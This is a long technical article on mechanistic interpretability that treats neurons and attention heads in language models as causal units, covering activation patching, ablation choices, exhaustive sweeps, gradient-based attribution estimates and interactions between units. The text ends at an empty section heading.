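# Neurons and attention heads as causal units in language models: testing, combining, interpreting and editing them

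## Neurons, attention heads and what it means for one to mediate a behaviour

Neurons and attention heads are small, countable parts of a language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what came before. To find out why a model behaves as it does, researchers can treat each of these parts as a possible cause. They change its value while the model runs, leave the rest alone, and measure how the output changes. This practice belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal components produce its behaviour. If a change of input affects the output through some part of the model, that part is a mediator of the effect.

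*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey in the journal *Computational Linguistics*, traces the idea of explaining a network unit by unit to 1986, when Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published the backpropagation training algorithm and inspected every activation and weight to check what their network had learned. Networks soon became too large to inspect this way. By the late 2010s a common tool was the probing classifier, a small model trained to predict some property, such as the grammatical number of a noun, from the network's activations. But a probe can succeed on information that the network holds and never uses. Interventions test directly whether the network uses the information. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied them systematically to language models,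 with a causal score for each neuron and each attention head.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, this vector has 768 numbers. The vector starts as a representation of the token and its position, and every layer adds something to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. The model predicts the next token from the final state of the stream at the last position.

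Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, and it consists of several attention heads side by side. For each position i, a head computes weights α_ij over the positions j up to and including i. The weights sum to one, and the head outputs a weighted sum of vectors v_j, one from each of those positions:

head output at i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

At a pronoun, for instance, one head might put most of its weight on the noun the pronoun refers to. The head's output is a vector, 64 numbers long in GPT-2 small. The block concatenates the outputs of all its heads, multiplies the result by a matrix and adds the product to the residual stream.

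The second block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. In GPT-2 it computes

a = GELU(W_in x + b_in)

MLP output = W_out a + b_out

Here x is the residual stream vector after a rescaling step, and GELU is a nonlinear function that maps strongly negative numbers to nearly zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The vector a has four times as many entries as x, or 3,072 in GPT-2 small. Each entry is one hidden unit.

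Many newer models have a gated MLP instead. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's technical report on an open-weight model of that name, describes one with three matrices. Two of them each produce a vector from x. The block passes one of these vectors through a nonlinearity, then multiplies the result by the other vector entry by entry. The third matrix maps the product back to the width of the stream. Each hidden unit is one entry of that product, so it is still a single number.

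Papers define "neuron" differently. For Mueller and colleagues, it is any single coordinate of any activation vector, including the residual stream and the outputs of both blocks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the word only for hidden MLP units. Vig and colleagues use it for the coordinates of each layer's representation of a word, while Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, use it for the coordinates of the MLP output, after W_out. Each MLP output coordinate is a weighted mixture of all the hidden units in its layer, so a result about hidden units does not carry over to output coordinates, or vice versa. From here on, a neuron is a hidden MLP unit and its activation is the value after the nonlinearity, except where a study defines it otherwise.

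### How many units there are

The numbers of heads and neurons follow from a model's published configuration. Hugging Face's documentation page *GPT-2* lists 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and a width of 768 for GPT-2 small. For GPT-2 XL, Yan and colleagues report 1,200 heads and 76,800 output coordinates, and there are again four times as many hidden neurons as output coordinates. Muse Glimmer has a width of 6,656 and 52 layers, each with 32 heads and 19,968 hidden units.

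| Model | Attention heads | Hidden MLP neurons | MLP output coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 36,864 | 9,216 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 307,200 | 76,800 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 1,664 | 1,038,336 | 346,112 |

Testing all of a model's heads takes less compute than testing all its neurons because there are fewer heads, and the gap widens as models grow. Muse Glimmer has roughly twenty times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL and more than three times as many hidden neurons, but fewer than one and a half times as many heads. The difference in number is greater still in larger models. Based on the layer sizes in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Mistral-Large, with about 123 billion parameters, has 8,448 heads and about 2.5 million hidden neurons.

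Muse Glimmer's heads are also less separate than the table suggests, because each group of 16 shares one set of the vectors v_j. A researcher can still overwrite the output of a single head, but changing the shared vectors affects all 16.

The number of units in a model depends on which vectors a researcher includes. For GPT-2 small, the Hugging Face software can return the stream at the start and after each of the 12 layers, which makes 13 × 768 = 9,984 coordinates. The MLP outputs add 9,216, the attention outputs another 9,216 and the hidden neurons 36,864. Under the broad definition of "neuron", the total is 65,280, nearly twice the number of hidden neurons and about seven times the number of MLP outputs. For Muse Glimmer, a researcher would also have to decide whether to include the image encoder, which has 50 layers of its own and is not in the table.

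A neuron takes a separate value at each token, so a ten-token prompt gives GPT-2 small 368,640 hidden activations, and a prompt that fills its context of 1,024 tokens gives 37.7 million. A researcher can overwrite a neuron at every position at once or treat each position as a separate candidate. Vig and colleagues limited the number of candidates by intervening on neurons only at the word for a profession, such as "nurse". *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes a search over every token position, but with whole layers in blocks of eight (for a Llama model) or nine (for a Qwen model) rather than single units. The activation counts above treat units one at a time, and there are far more possible sets of units.

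### Total effect and indirect effect

The vocabulary of mediation comes from the statistics of cause and effect. Vig and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A drug for a disease has a side effect, patients take aspirin for the side effect, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin. In a language model, the edit to the prompt corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or head corresponds to the aspirin.

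To put this in numbers, a researcher needs two inputs, x and x′, and a metric m that turns the model's output into one number. Write z_i(x) for the activation of unit i on input x. The total effect (TE) is what changing the input does to the metric:

TE = m(x′) − m(x)

The indirect effect (IE) of unit i keeps the old input and changes only the unit:

IE_i = m(x, with z_i set to z_i(x′)) − m(x)

The model then computes everything after unit i using the new value. Mueller and colleagues reverse the second formula, subtracting the metric after from the metric before, so readers need to check which sign convention a paper uses. They also allow the new value to come from sources other than x′.

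Let x be "The key", x′ be "The keys", and m be the model's raw score for "are" as the next word minus its score for "is". Suppose m is −1.0 on "The key" and 2.0 on "The keys" (invented numbers), so the total effect is 3.0. We then run the model on "The key" again, but overwrite one neuron's activation with the value it had on "The keys". If m rises to −0.4, the indirect effect is 0.6, so changing this neuron alone reproduces a fifth of the total effect.

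Shares such as this 0.2 need not sum to one. If neuron A affects the output only by setting neuron B, and B carries the whole effect, then each has a share of 1 and the two sum to 2. If the output changes only when A and B both change, each has a share of 0, though together they account for the whole effect. In GPT-2 small, Yan and colleagues found that the joint effect of two heads, or of two MLP layers, was larger than the sum of their single effects for some pairs and smaller for others.

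A unit's direct effect is the effect of changing the input while holding that unit at its old value, so it measures the influence that bypasses the unit. In a linear model, a unit's direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total effect. Vig and colleagues found that this roughly held for the ten heads with the largest indirect effects in GPT-2 small, which surprised them because the model is nonlinear. This does not imply that the effects of *different* heads add up.

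The whole residual stream after some layer is the opposite extreme from a single neuron. Later layers receive all their input through it, so overwriting all of it, at every position, with its values from the run on x′ gives exactly the output for x′. The indirect effect then equals the total effect, and the researcher learns nothing about where in the stream the relevant information sits.

The size of an effect is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured. Vig and colleagues measured gender bias as a ratio of probabilities. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 0.03 and "she" about 0.22, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio when "nurse" is replaced with "man", which here is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. Averaged over their sentences about professions,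 the total effect for GPT-2 small was 112. It was 0.25 on Winobias, a set of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, for which they used a different edit and different continuations. An indirect effect of 0.1 would therefore be negligible on the first dataset and substantial on the second.

For heads, the experimenter must also choose what to overwrite. Vig and colleagues replaced the attention weights α_ij, which changes where a head draws its information from but does not directly replace the vectors v_j. Replacing the head's output overwrites the result of combining the weights and vectors.

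### The replacement value

So far the new activation has come from a second input, a method many papers call activation patching. Researchers also replace an activation with its mean over many inputs or with zero. Both are forms of ablation, which aims to remove the information a unit carries. Researchers also add random noise to activations. These four methods can single out different units.

Two imaginary neurons show why. Each adds its activation to the "are" minus "is" metric. Neuron A's activation is 4.0 on every prompt. Neuron B's is 0 when the subject is singular and 2.0 when it is plural. The table gives the effect of overwriting each neuron's activation on the prompt "The key".

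| Replacement value | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on "The keys" | 0 | +2.0 |
| Mean over equal numbers of singular and plural prompts | 0 | +1.0 |
| Zero | −4.0 | 0 |

Patching identifies neuron B, which tracks grammatical number, but not neuron A, while zeroing identifies A but not B. Adding noise in proportion to the spread of each neuron's activations would leave A unchanged and would raise B's activation on some runs and lower it on others.

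Mueller and colleagues compare ways of replacing a unit's activation in terms of precision and recall. Patching from a minimally different input has high precision because it picks out units that respond to that one contrast, but it misses units that the task needs and that behave alike on both inputs. It also requires carefully matched pairs of prompts. Replacing activations with a constant, such as zero or the mean, needs no pairs and catches more units, including units of little interest. Their example is a neuron that detects the word "dog". Ablating it may well lower the probability of "is" after a singular subject, but studying the neuron would not explain how the model handles agreement in general.

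Another problem with zero is that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. Neuron A never takes that value in normal running, so part of the −4.0 may only reflect putting the model in a state that doesn't normally occur. A mean is usually a more ordinary value, but it depends on whether it is taken over general text, prompts from the task, or only the altered prompts. Other options are the activation on a randomly drawn input (resample ablation) and the constant that does least damage to the model's predictions (optimal ablation). Noise can be added either to the unit itself or to the representations of the input tokens.

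The choice of replacement value affects results for methods as well as for units. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares ways of ranking model components, some of which use gradients to estimate how sensitive the output is to a small change in each component. The gradient methods that did well when the replacement values came from another input did much less well with zeros. The floor of one accuracy score also moved from 0 to about 0.5, and the score needed a correction before the two settings were comparable. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), on a vision model, criticises studies for often leaving the replacement value, the metric and the reference inputs unstated. Without those three facts, a reader can conclude little from "the effect of head 5 was 0.1". A sensible precaution is to repeat the experiment with a second kind of value, as *How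 Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does by rerunning its main zero-ablation experiments with means.

### What a study is for

Which units count as a good result depends on the purpose, and Mueller and colleagues distinguish three. A researcher may want to explain, in terms people can follow, how the model does a task. She may want to test a hypothesis she already has about the mechanism. Or she may only want to find where the model does something so that she can edit the model there, whether or not anyone understands the mechanism.

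They judge results by four criteria: sparsity (using as little of the model as possible), generality (covering the widest range of inputs), selectivity (accounting for the behaviour in question and as little else as possible) and faithfulness (how closely the chosen units reproduce what the full model does). These criteria conflict. Choosing the entire model gives perfect faithfulness but no sparsity, and a single neuron, the sparsest choice, may reproduce only a fifth of the effect.

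An explanation should do well on all four, and people should be able to understand it, which is the hardest thing to measure. For testing a hypothesis, readability matters less and faithfulness is stricter, because the output has to change in the way the hypothesis predicts. If a neuron carries the number of the subject, then setting it to its plural value should make the model prefer "are", and a drop in accuracy alone would not be enough. For editing, the main test is how well the edited model performs. Retraining every parameter might achieve the desired change, but because the edit isn't sparse, it may have side effects or fail on unfamiliar inputs.

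Neurons and heads meet some of these criteria better than others. They are native parts of the model, so a researcher can find them without training anything extra, and neurons are very sparse. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and so does a head, which makes both less selective. Mueller and colleagues therefore rate neurons low for explaining behaviour and higher for checking hypotheses and locating behaviours. Selectivity is also the criterion researchers seldom measure. According to the survey, they tend to assume that a faithful and sparse set of units will also be selective, and this assumption still needs testing. An indirect effect cannot test it, because it is measured with one metric on one set of prompts. The neuron with a share of 0.2 on "The key" may matter more to some other task that nobody ran.

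## Testing every neuron and head one at a time

The most direct way to find the parts of a model that matter to a task is to measure the indirect effect of each part in turn. The parts are usually whole layers, single units or directions (weighted combinations of neurons). These differ greatly in number, so the amount of work depends on which is tested.

### Layers, units and directions

GPT-2 small has only 12 layers, so even a slow method can test them all. But overwriting a layer's whole output at every position gives the total effect, so every layer gets the same score. Researchers learn more by overwriting a layer at only one position, or by overwriting only the output of its MLP or attention block. Even then, if the sixth MLP turns out to matter at the word "key", any of its 3,072 neurons could be responsible. Mueller and colleagues see layers as useful for narrowing down a search,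 or as enough for some kinds of editing.

Unlike neurons and heads, directions are infinite in number. For example, if two neurons have activations a₁ and a₂, then 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂ is one direction and 0.79a₁ + 0.61a₂ is another. To find a useful direction, a researcher has to fit the coefficients by training. This adds parameters that are not part of the model, and the result depends partly on the training data and on chance. However, a direction often matches a human concept better than a single neuron does.

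Neurons and heads lie in between. A model has a finite number of them, and a researcher can list them all without a theory of how the model does the task.

Heads are usually the better place to start, because there are few of them and only attention moves information between positions. So if a task requires the model to connect one token with another, such as a pronoun with a noun, some head must be involved. But a head's output is a vector, so a researcher can know that a head matters without knowing what information it passes on. Neurons are the better choice when the model seems to add information at a position rather than move it from another one, or when the researcher wants a single number to adjust.

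Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) used different prompts for attention components and neurons in some of the experiments in *AtP*. They tested attention components on "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", where the model has to retrieve "Jessica" from earlier in the sentence. They tested neurons on a prompt that gives the city Barcelona and asks for the country, because previous research had linked such recall to early MLPs and a few late heads.

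### An exhaustive sweep, step by step

An exhaustive sweep intervenes on every unit in turn. With activation patching, it goes as follows.

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The key" and "The keys". Both prompts in a pair should have the same number of tokens, so that positions line up. Set some pairs aside.
2. Choose a metric, for instance the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is".
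3. Run the model on both prompts of a pair. Record the metric on the original prompt, and store the activations from the other prompt as replacement values.
4. Run the model on the original prompt again with one unit overwritten, and subtract the old metric from the new one. Restore the unit and move on to the next.
5. Average each unit's effects over all the pairs.
6. Rank the units.
7. Measure the top units again on the pairs set aside in step 1.

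The averaging in step 5 can hide effects that cancel across prompts. A neuron that raises the metric by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest has an average effect of zero. Taking absolute values before averaging avoids this, but it loses the sign and turns random variation into a positive score.

The retest matters because the sweep picks out extremes from many noisy measurements. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 36,864 neurons had any effect on average, and the measured averages differed from zero only by chance. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, we would still expect about one neuron to measure more than four standard errors above zero. The highest of 144 heads would typically reach about 2.5 standard errors. A threshold that would be convincing for one unit tested alone is therefore far too lenient for the highest-scoring unit in a sweep, and more so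 for neurons than for heads.

Mueller and colleagues point out that an exhaustive sweep has the great advantage of covering every candidate without a prior guess about where to look. For each pair of prompts, it requires one forward pass (a complete run of the model) per unit, plus two runs to record the starting values. For GPT-2 small, that is 146 runs per pair for heads and 36,866 for neurons, or 43,800 and about 11 million runs for 300 pairs. At an assumed speed of 1,000 short prompts a second, the heads take 44 seconds and the neurons about three hours. Testing the neurons separately at each position of a ten-token prompt takes 31 hours.

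Sweeping a larger model takes more computation because it has more units and each run takes longer. GPT-2 XL has about 13 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small and 8.3 times as many heads and neurons, so either sweep takes roughly 110 times as much computation. With the same computing power, the neuron sweep would take two weeks. Researchers can roughly halve the computation by storing the activations of the layers below the overwritten unit, which the intervention can't change, but this offsets little of the increase. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

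### The founding study: gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) ran sweeps over both neurons and heads in five sizes of GPT-2, using different data for neurons than for heads. They describe the sweeps in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a longer version of their paper on gender bias.

To test neurons, they put 169 professions into 17 sentence templates, making 2,873 prompts such as "The nurse said that". In each prompt they replaced the profession with "man" or "woman", whichever went against the stereotype, and measured the change in the ratio of "he" to "she". A neuron here is one coordinate of the profession word's representation, not a hidden MLP unit. GPT-2 small has 9,984 such coordinates, including those of the word's embedding, the vector that represents it before the first layer.

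To test heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences from Winobias and Winogender in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. They had 290 usable sentences from Winobias, in sets of 160 and 130, and 44 from Winogender. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". A likely continuation is "was caring" if "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" if "she" is the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and measured the shift between the two continuations. Then they kept "she" and replaced the attention weights of one head at a time with the weights that head had when the pronoun was "he".

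Vig and colleagues based their main results for heads on a filtered set of sentences. They removed sentences with a negative total effect, then the quarter of the remaining sentences with the lowest total effect. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of the 160 sentences in the main Winobias set and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. The main head results therefore describe only sentences on which the model shows the bias.

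| Model | Total effect, Winobias | Total effect, Winogender | Total effect, professions | Sum of single-neuron effects, professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.9 | 6.8 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.3 | 4.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.77 | 0.32 | 116.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.2 | 2.9 |

A copy of GPT-2 small with random weights served as a control. Its total effect on the professions was 0.12, a thousandth of the trained model's. The difference was smaller on Winobias, where the total effect was 0.07 for the control and 0.25 for the trained model. The averages also combine prompts with different effects. In the trained GPT-2 small, the total effect was 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones.

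**Heads.** A few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the others, in every size of GPT-2 and on both collections. The random model showed no such pattern. In GPT-2 small, overwriting ten heads together had as large an effect as overwriting all 144. The first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5 (counting from zero). Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect, counteracting the ten.

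From the pronoun, head 10 in layer 5 attended to the person who fits the stereotype, head 8 in the same layer to the words just after that person, and head 6 in layer 4 to the other person. These were the three strongest heads. An earlier study had already connected head 10 with pronouns, based only on its attention patterns. The strongest heads overlapped considerably between the different sets of sentences, which serves as a retest of the kind in step 7.

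The neurons with the largest effects were in the embedding and the first layer, and effects rose slightly again in the middle layers. Overwriting the top 4% of neurons in GPT-2 small matched the effect of overwriting all of them, and 57% of those top neurons were in the embedding and the first layer.

The 4% is less striking given that a known 7.7% of the candidates was certain to be enough. These are the 768 coordinates of the embedding of "nurse". Overwriting them all with the embedding of "man" is the same as changing the word, so it must give the total effect. The sweep found a group of about 400, roughly half as many, that does as well. Vig and colleagues also noticed that a coordinate often has a similar effect in one layer after another. They traced this partly to the residual stream, which carries a value forward unless a layer changes it. Some of the 9,984 candidates therefore repeat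 the same information.

### Single effects and group effects in the gender study

The sum of the single-head effects was close to the effect of overwriting all heads at once, with a gap of 0.7% to 11.3% depending on the model. Vig and colleagues conclude that heads work mostly independently. The single-neuron effects, however, added up to only 4.0 in GPT-2 small, while the joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues call this synergy, meaning that neurons strengthen one another's effects.

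Part of that gap comes from the metric, which is a ratio of probabilities. Suppose each neuron i adds a fixed amount d_i to the logarithm of the ratio, with no interaction at all. Overwriting one neuron then multiplies the ratio by e^(d_i), and overwriting all of them multiplies it by e^(Σd_i). On a single prompt:

effect of neuron i alone = e^(d_i) − 1

effect of all together = e^(Σd_i) − 1

For the joint effect to be 112.3, the d_i must sum to ln(113.3), or about 4.7. If 400 neurons contribute equally, each has a single effect of about 0.012, and the single effects sum to about 4.8, compared with the 4.0 that Vig and colleagues measured. An average over many prompts won't match this calculation exactly, but neurons whose effects add on a logarithmic scale could produce a gap as large as the one they found between the joint effect and the summed single effects. They report that their results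 also hold under other metrics, such as the difference between the two probabilities, but that isn't a logarithmic scale either.

The same arithmetic makes the heads look more independent. The total effect for GPT-2 small on Winobias is 0.25, and ln(1.25) is 0.22, so the choice of scale hardly matters here. The contrast between independent heads and synergistic neurons may therefore reflect the size of the effects in the two datasets more than a difference between the two kinds of unit.

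### How far the pattern extends

Vig and colleagues repeated some of the tests on five other models. The effect was again concentrated in a few heads in Transformer-XL and XLNet, which they also used to predict text from left to right. In BERT-large, which fills in missing words, the effect was concentrated in a few heads under one way of scoring the continuations but not under another. In the neuron tests, none of the five models showed GPT-2's pattern of a strong effect at the embeddings followed by a rapid drop.

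Even within GPT-2, which layers contain the neurons with the largest effects depends on the words being swapped and measured. When Vig and colleagues replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they", the effects spread over all layers. Only about 30 of the top 100 neurons in GPT-2 small came from the embedding and the first layer.

Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, used the same kind of sweep to compare models before and after treatments meant to reduce gender bias, such as further training on text with the gendered words swapped. The neurons whose effects changed most were in the first two layers, counting the embedding as a layer. We'd expect the most change there, since the effects in GPT-2 were largest in those layers to begin with.

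### Subject-verb agreement

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied the neuron sweep to grammar. They used 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures. In some structures, the verb directly follows its subject ("The athlete confuses"), while in others, adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause separate the two ("The mother behind the cars approves"). They switched the subject between singular and plural and measured the ratio of the wrong verb form to the right one. For the adjacent structures, total effects ranged from 1,000 to 5,000, compared with at most 225 in the gender study. They note that this is expected, because training directly rewards a model for predicting grammatical words.

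In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the effects of the strongest neurons followed two patterns across the layers. When the subject and verb were adjacent, the effects kept growing towards the top layers. When even one word separated them, the effects peaked at the embedding and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that the models use a different mechanism for each case. XLNet showed a single pattern for all structures.

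Some of this difference may come from where the intervention was made. If they overwrote the neurons at the subject, as Vig and colleagues did at the profession, the fall to zero is unavoidable. GPT-2 predicts the verb from the residual stream at the last position, and nothing at an earlier position can affect that stream after the final attention block. When the verb comes right after the subject, the subject is the last position, so its top-layer neurons feed directly into the prediction. The peak in the upper-middle layers is better evidence of a separate mechanism, because it doesn't follow from the network's architecture.

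They also tested whether the same neurons handle different structures. For each structure, they took the top 5% of neurons in every layer and counted how many each pair of structures shared. In layer 21 of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers, linguistically similar structures shared more neurons. But they chose that layer because it showed this pattern best, so the pattern is probably weaker in other layers. They found no consistent pattern they could interpret in GPT-2's heads. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) still describes the sharing of individual heads between grammatical constructions as largely unexplored by causal methods.

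### Estimating all the effects at once

A sweep over neurons soon becomes too expensive, so researchers often estimate the effects instead. The usual method is attribution patching, which Neel Nanda, one of Kramár's co-authors, described in 2022. It relies on the gradient ∂m/∂z_i, the rate at which the metric m changes when the activation z_i changes slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that networks are trained with, computes this rate for every activation in one backward pass through the model. Multiplying it by the size of the change gives the estimate:

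estimated IE_i = (z_i(x′) − z_i(x)) × ∂m/∂z_i, with the gradient taken on x

Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.5 on "The key" and 2.0 on "The keys", and the gradient on "The key" is 0.3. The estimated effect of replacing 0.5 with 2.0 is the change in activation times the gradient, or 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. If overwriting the neuron changes the metric by 0.6, the estimate is a quarter too low, but good enough to place the neuron near the top of a ranking. A head's output is a vector, so its estimate uses a dot product.

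For each pair of prompts, the method takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many units there are. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total for the neurons of GPT-2 small is equivalent to about four forward passes instead of 36,866.

Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to decide which units to test. They go down the ranking and actually patch each of the top units, which reveals any that the estimates ranked too high. A unit ranked far too low is a worse problem, because nobody will test it.

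### How the estimate misses a unit

Such misses happen when the gradient on the original prompt poorly predicts the effect of a large change. The clearest case is saturation, where a function has levelled off, so small changes to its input hardly affect its output.

When a head divides its attention between two tokens, the weight on the first is σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is that token's score minus the other's. In this example, s is 8 on the original prompt, so the weight is 0.9997. Patching the head's query, the vector used to score each token, changes s to −2 and lowers the weight to 0.12. If the metric is 3 times the weight, the true effect is 3 × (0.12 − 0.9997), or about −2.64. But the curve is almost flat at s = 8, with a slope of about 0.000335. Multiplying the change in s by the metric's slope gives an estimate of −10 × 3 × 0.000335, or about −0.01. This is more than 250 times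 too small, so a head with a large effect ends up near the bottom of the list.

Cancellation also causes misses. A unit can affect the output both directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers, and these effects can have opposite signs. Suppose the direct path adds 2.0 to the metric and the path through one later layer subtracts 1.8, so the true effect is 0.2. If the estimate for the later layer is off by about a tenth, at −1.99, the estimated total is 0.01, which is 20 times smaller than the true effect.

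### Repairs and a bound on what remains

Kramár and colleagues propose an improved method, AtP\*, with a separate fix for each problem. For saturated attention, it recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key (a key is the vector that a query is matched against) and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example, this gives the correct answer, 3 × (0.12 − 0.9997). Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

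To handle cancellation, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. When it blocks the layer that carried the −1.99, the estimate for the example unit rises from 0.01 to 2.0. The final score averages the absolute values from these passes, so the unit moves up the ranking. Kramár and colleagues call this GradDrop. Reusing intermediate results cuts the extra computation by about half. With both remedies, GPT-2 small would need the equivalent of about 30 forward passes per pair of prompts. That is far less computation than a sweep, and less than patching the top few hundred units to check them.

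They tested the methods on Pythia, a family of open language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared how many forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the units with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching did better than every alternative they tried, including patching units in random order and patching them in groups. AtP\* found important units that the plain method missed. On the city prompt in the 12-billion-parameter model, most of the gain for attention came from the fix for queries and keys.

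GradDrop raised the ranking of three neurons that the plain method had placed far too low. For two of them, the effect along the straight path was 5 and 12 times the total effect, which is what cancellation would produce. The third had no straight path to the output, so that form of cancellation can't explain its low ranking. GradDrop helped less when averaged over many prompts, because a cancellation on one prompt often doesn't occur on another. The comparison covers few tasks, several of them with just one pair of prompts, because checking an estimate requires the compute-intensive sweep that it was meant to replace.

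Even AtP\* can miss units with large effects, so Kramár and colleagues add a statistical check. They set aside the top-ranked units, 1,024 in their example, and patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining unit, they compare the average effect of subsets that contain it with that of subsets that don't. If a unit had a large effect, the two averages should differ. From these differences they calculate an upper limit, at a confidence level such as 99%, on the size of any effect the ranking missed. Testing more subsets tightens the limit. They assume that the effect of a set is roughly the sum of its members' effects, so the limit is least reliable where units interact strongly.

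In 2026, Mueller and colleagues still described gradient estimates as "not always accurate". They point to newer versions inspired by integrated gradients, a technique that averages the slope at several points between the old value and the new one. In the saturation example, averaging the slopes at s = 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1 gives an estimate of −2.68, close to the true −2.64, but each point needs its own gradient. The replacement value can also affect accuracy, because a straight-line estimate tends to get worse with distance, and zero, for instance, may be far from an activation's normal value.

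A more accurate estimate only brings the ranking closer to that of the full sweep. Because the full sweep tests units one at a time, it would give a score of zero to a unit that matters only in combination with another.

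## When units act together

A sweep can rank the wrong units first even if it measures each unit's individual effect exactly. This happens when units can substitute for one another or when they have an effect only together.

### Redundancy and joint need

Suppose two units, A and B, each have an activation of 1 on a clean prompt, where the model shows some behaviour, and 0 on a corrupted prompt, an altered version where it doesn't. The metric is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't. Either unit alone may be enough to produce the behaviour, or both may be needed.

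A researcher can test the units in two directions. She can run the clean prompt and ablate units, here by setting them to 0, or she can run the corrupted prompt and restore units to their values on the clean prompt.

| Intervention | Effect if either unit suffices | Effect if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate A alone, or B alone | 0 | −1 |
| Ablate both | −1 | −1 |
| Restore A alone, or B alone | +1 | 0 |
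| Restore both | +1 | +1 |

When two units back each other up, ablating them one at a time gives each a score of zero, though together they produce the whole behaviour. When two units work only together, restoring them one at a time also gives each a score of zero. So a researcher who suspects that units back each other up should restore them one at a time or ablate them in groups, and one who suspects that they work only together should ablate them one at a time. When effects are additive, ablating and restoring a unit change the output by equal amounts in opposite directions, so a large difference in size is evidence that units interact.

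The label depends on which behaviour is being described. If the model prefers "are" only when both A and B are on, then it prefers "is" when either one is off.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) recommends testing units in both directions. Heimersheim and Nanda had already proposed this for matched prompts, calling the two directions noising and denoising. Mueller extends the advice to experiments without matched prompts, where researchers would ablate a unit when it is active, inject a high activation when it is inactive, and count it as a cause if either intervention changes the behaviour.

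Even this rule can miss units. If a behaviour needs any two of three units, ablating one leaves enough to produce it, and restoring only one does not bring it back, so each unit scores zero in both directions.

Redundancy can also be partial. Mueller describes two neurons that feed a third unit whose output levels off. Suppose that output is σ(4(a + b) − 2), where a and b are the neurons' activations (1 for on, 0 for off) and σ is the S-shaped function from the saturation example. The output is 0.998 with both neurons on, 0.881 with one on and 0.119 with neither. Ablating one lowers the output by 0.117, while ablating both lowers it by 0.878, nearly four times the sum of the single effects. Restoring one after both are ablated raises it by 0.762. A sweep of single ablations would find these neurons but rank them far too low.

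### How a small effect hides a large one

The first case, where either A or B is enough, can also include a unit C. C adds 0.1 to the metric whatever A and B do, so the metric is 1.1 on the clean prompt.

| Units ablated | Drop in the metric |
|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 0 |
| C alone | 0.1 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0.1 |
| A and B | 1.0 |

Suppose we want to find the two units whose joint ablation does the most damage. Top-k selection takes the k units with the largest individual effects, so it picks C and then has to break a tie between A and B. Greedy selection adds, at each step, the unit that most increases the effect of the set chosen so far. It also picks C first, and A and B are then tied again because ablating either one along with C adds nothing. Both methods end with a drop of 0.1 and miss the pair A and B, which has a drop of 1.0.

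A larger set doesn't necessarily help. With a hundred units like C, both methods would take all hundred before touching A or B.

Greedy selection has an advantage over top-k selection when units have detectable individual effects that overlap. If we restore units instead, A and B score 1 each and C scores 0.1. Top-k selection picks A and B, whose joint effect is still 1. Greedy selection picks one of them and then C, because the other adds nothing, for a total of 1.1.

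### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

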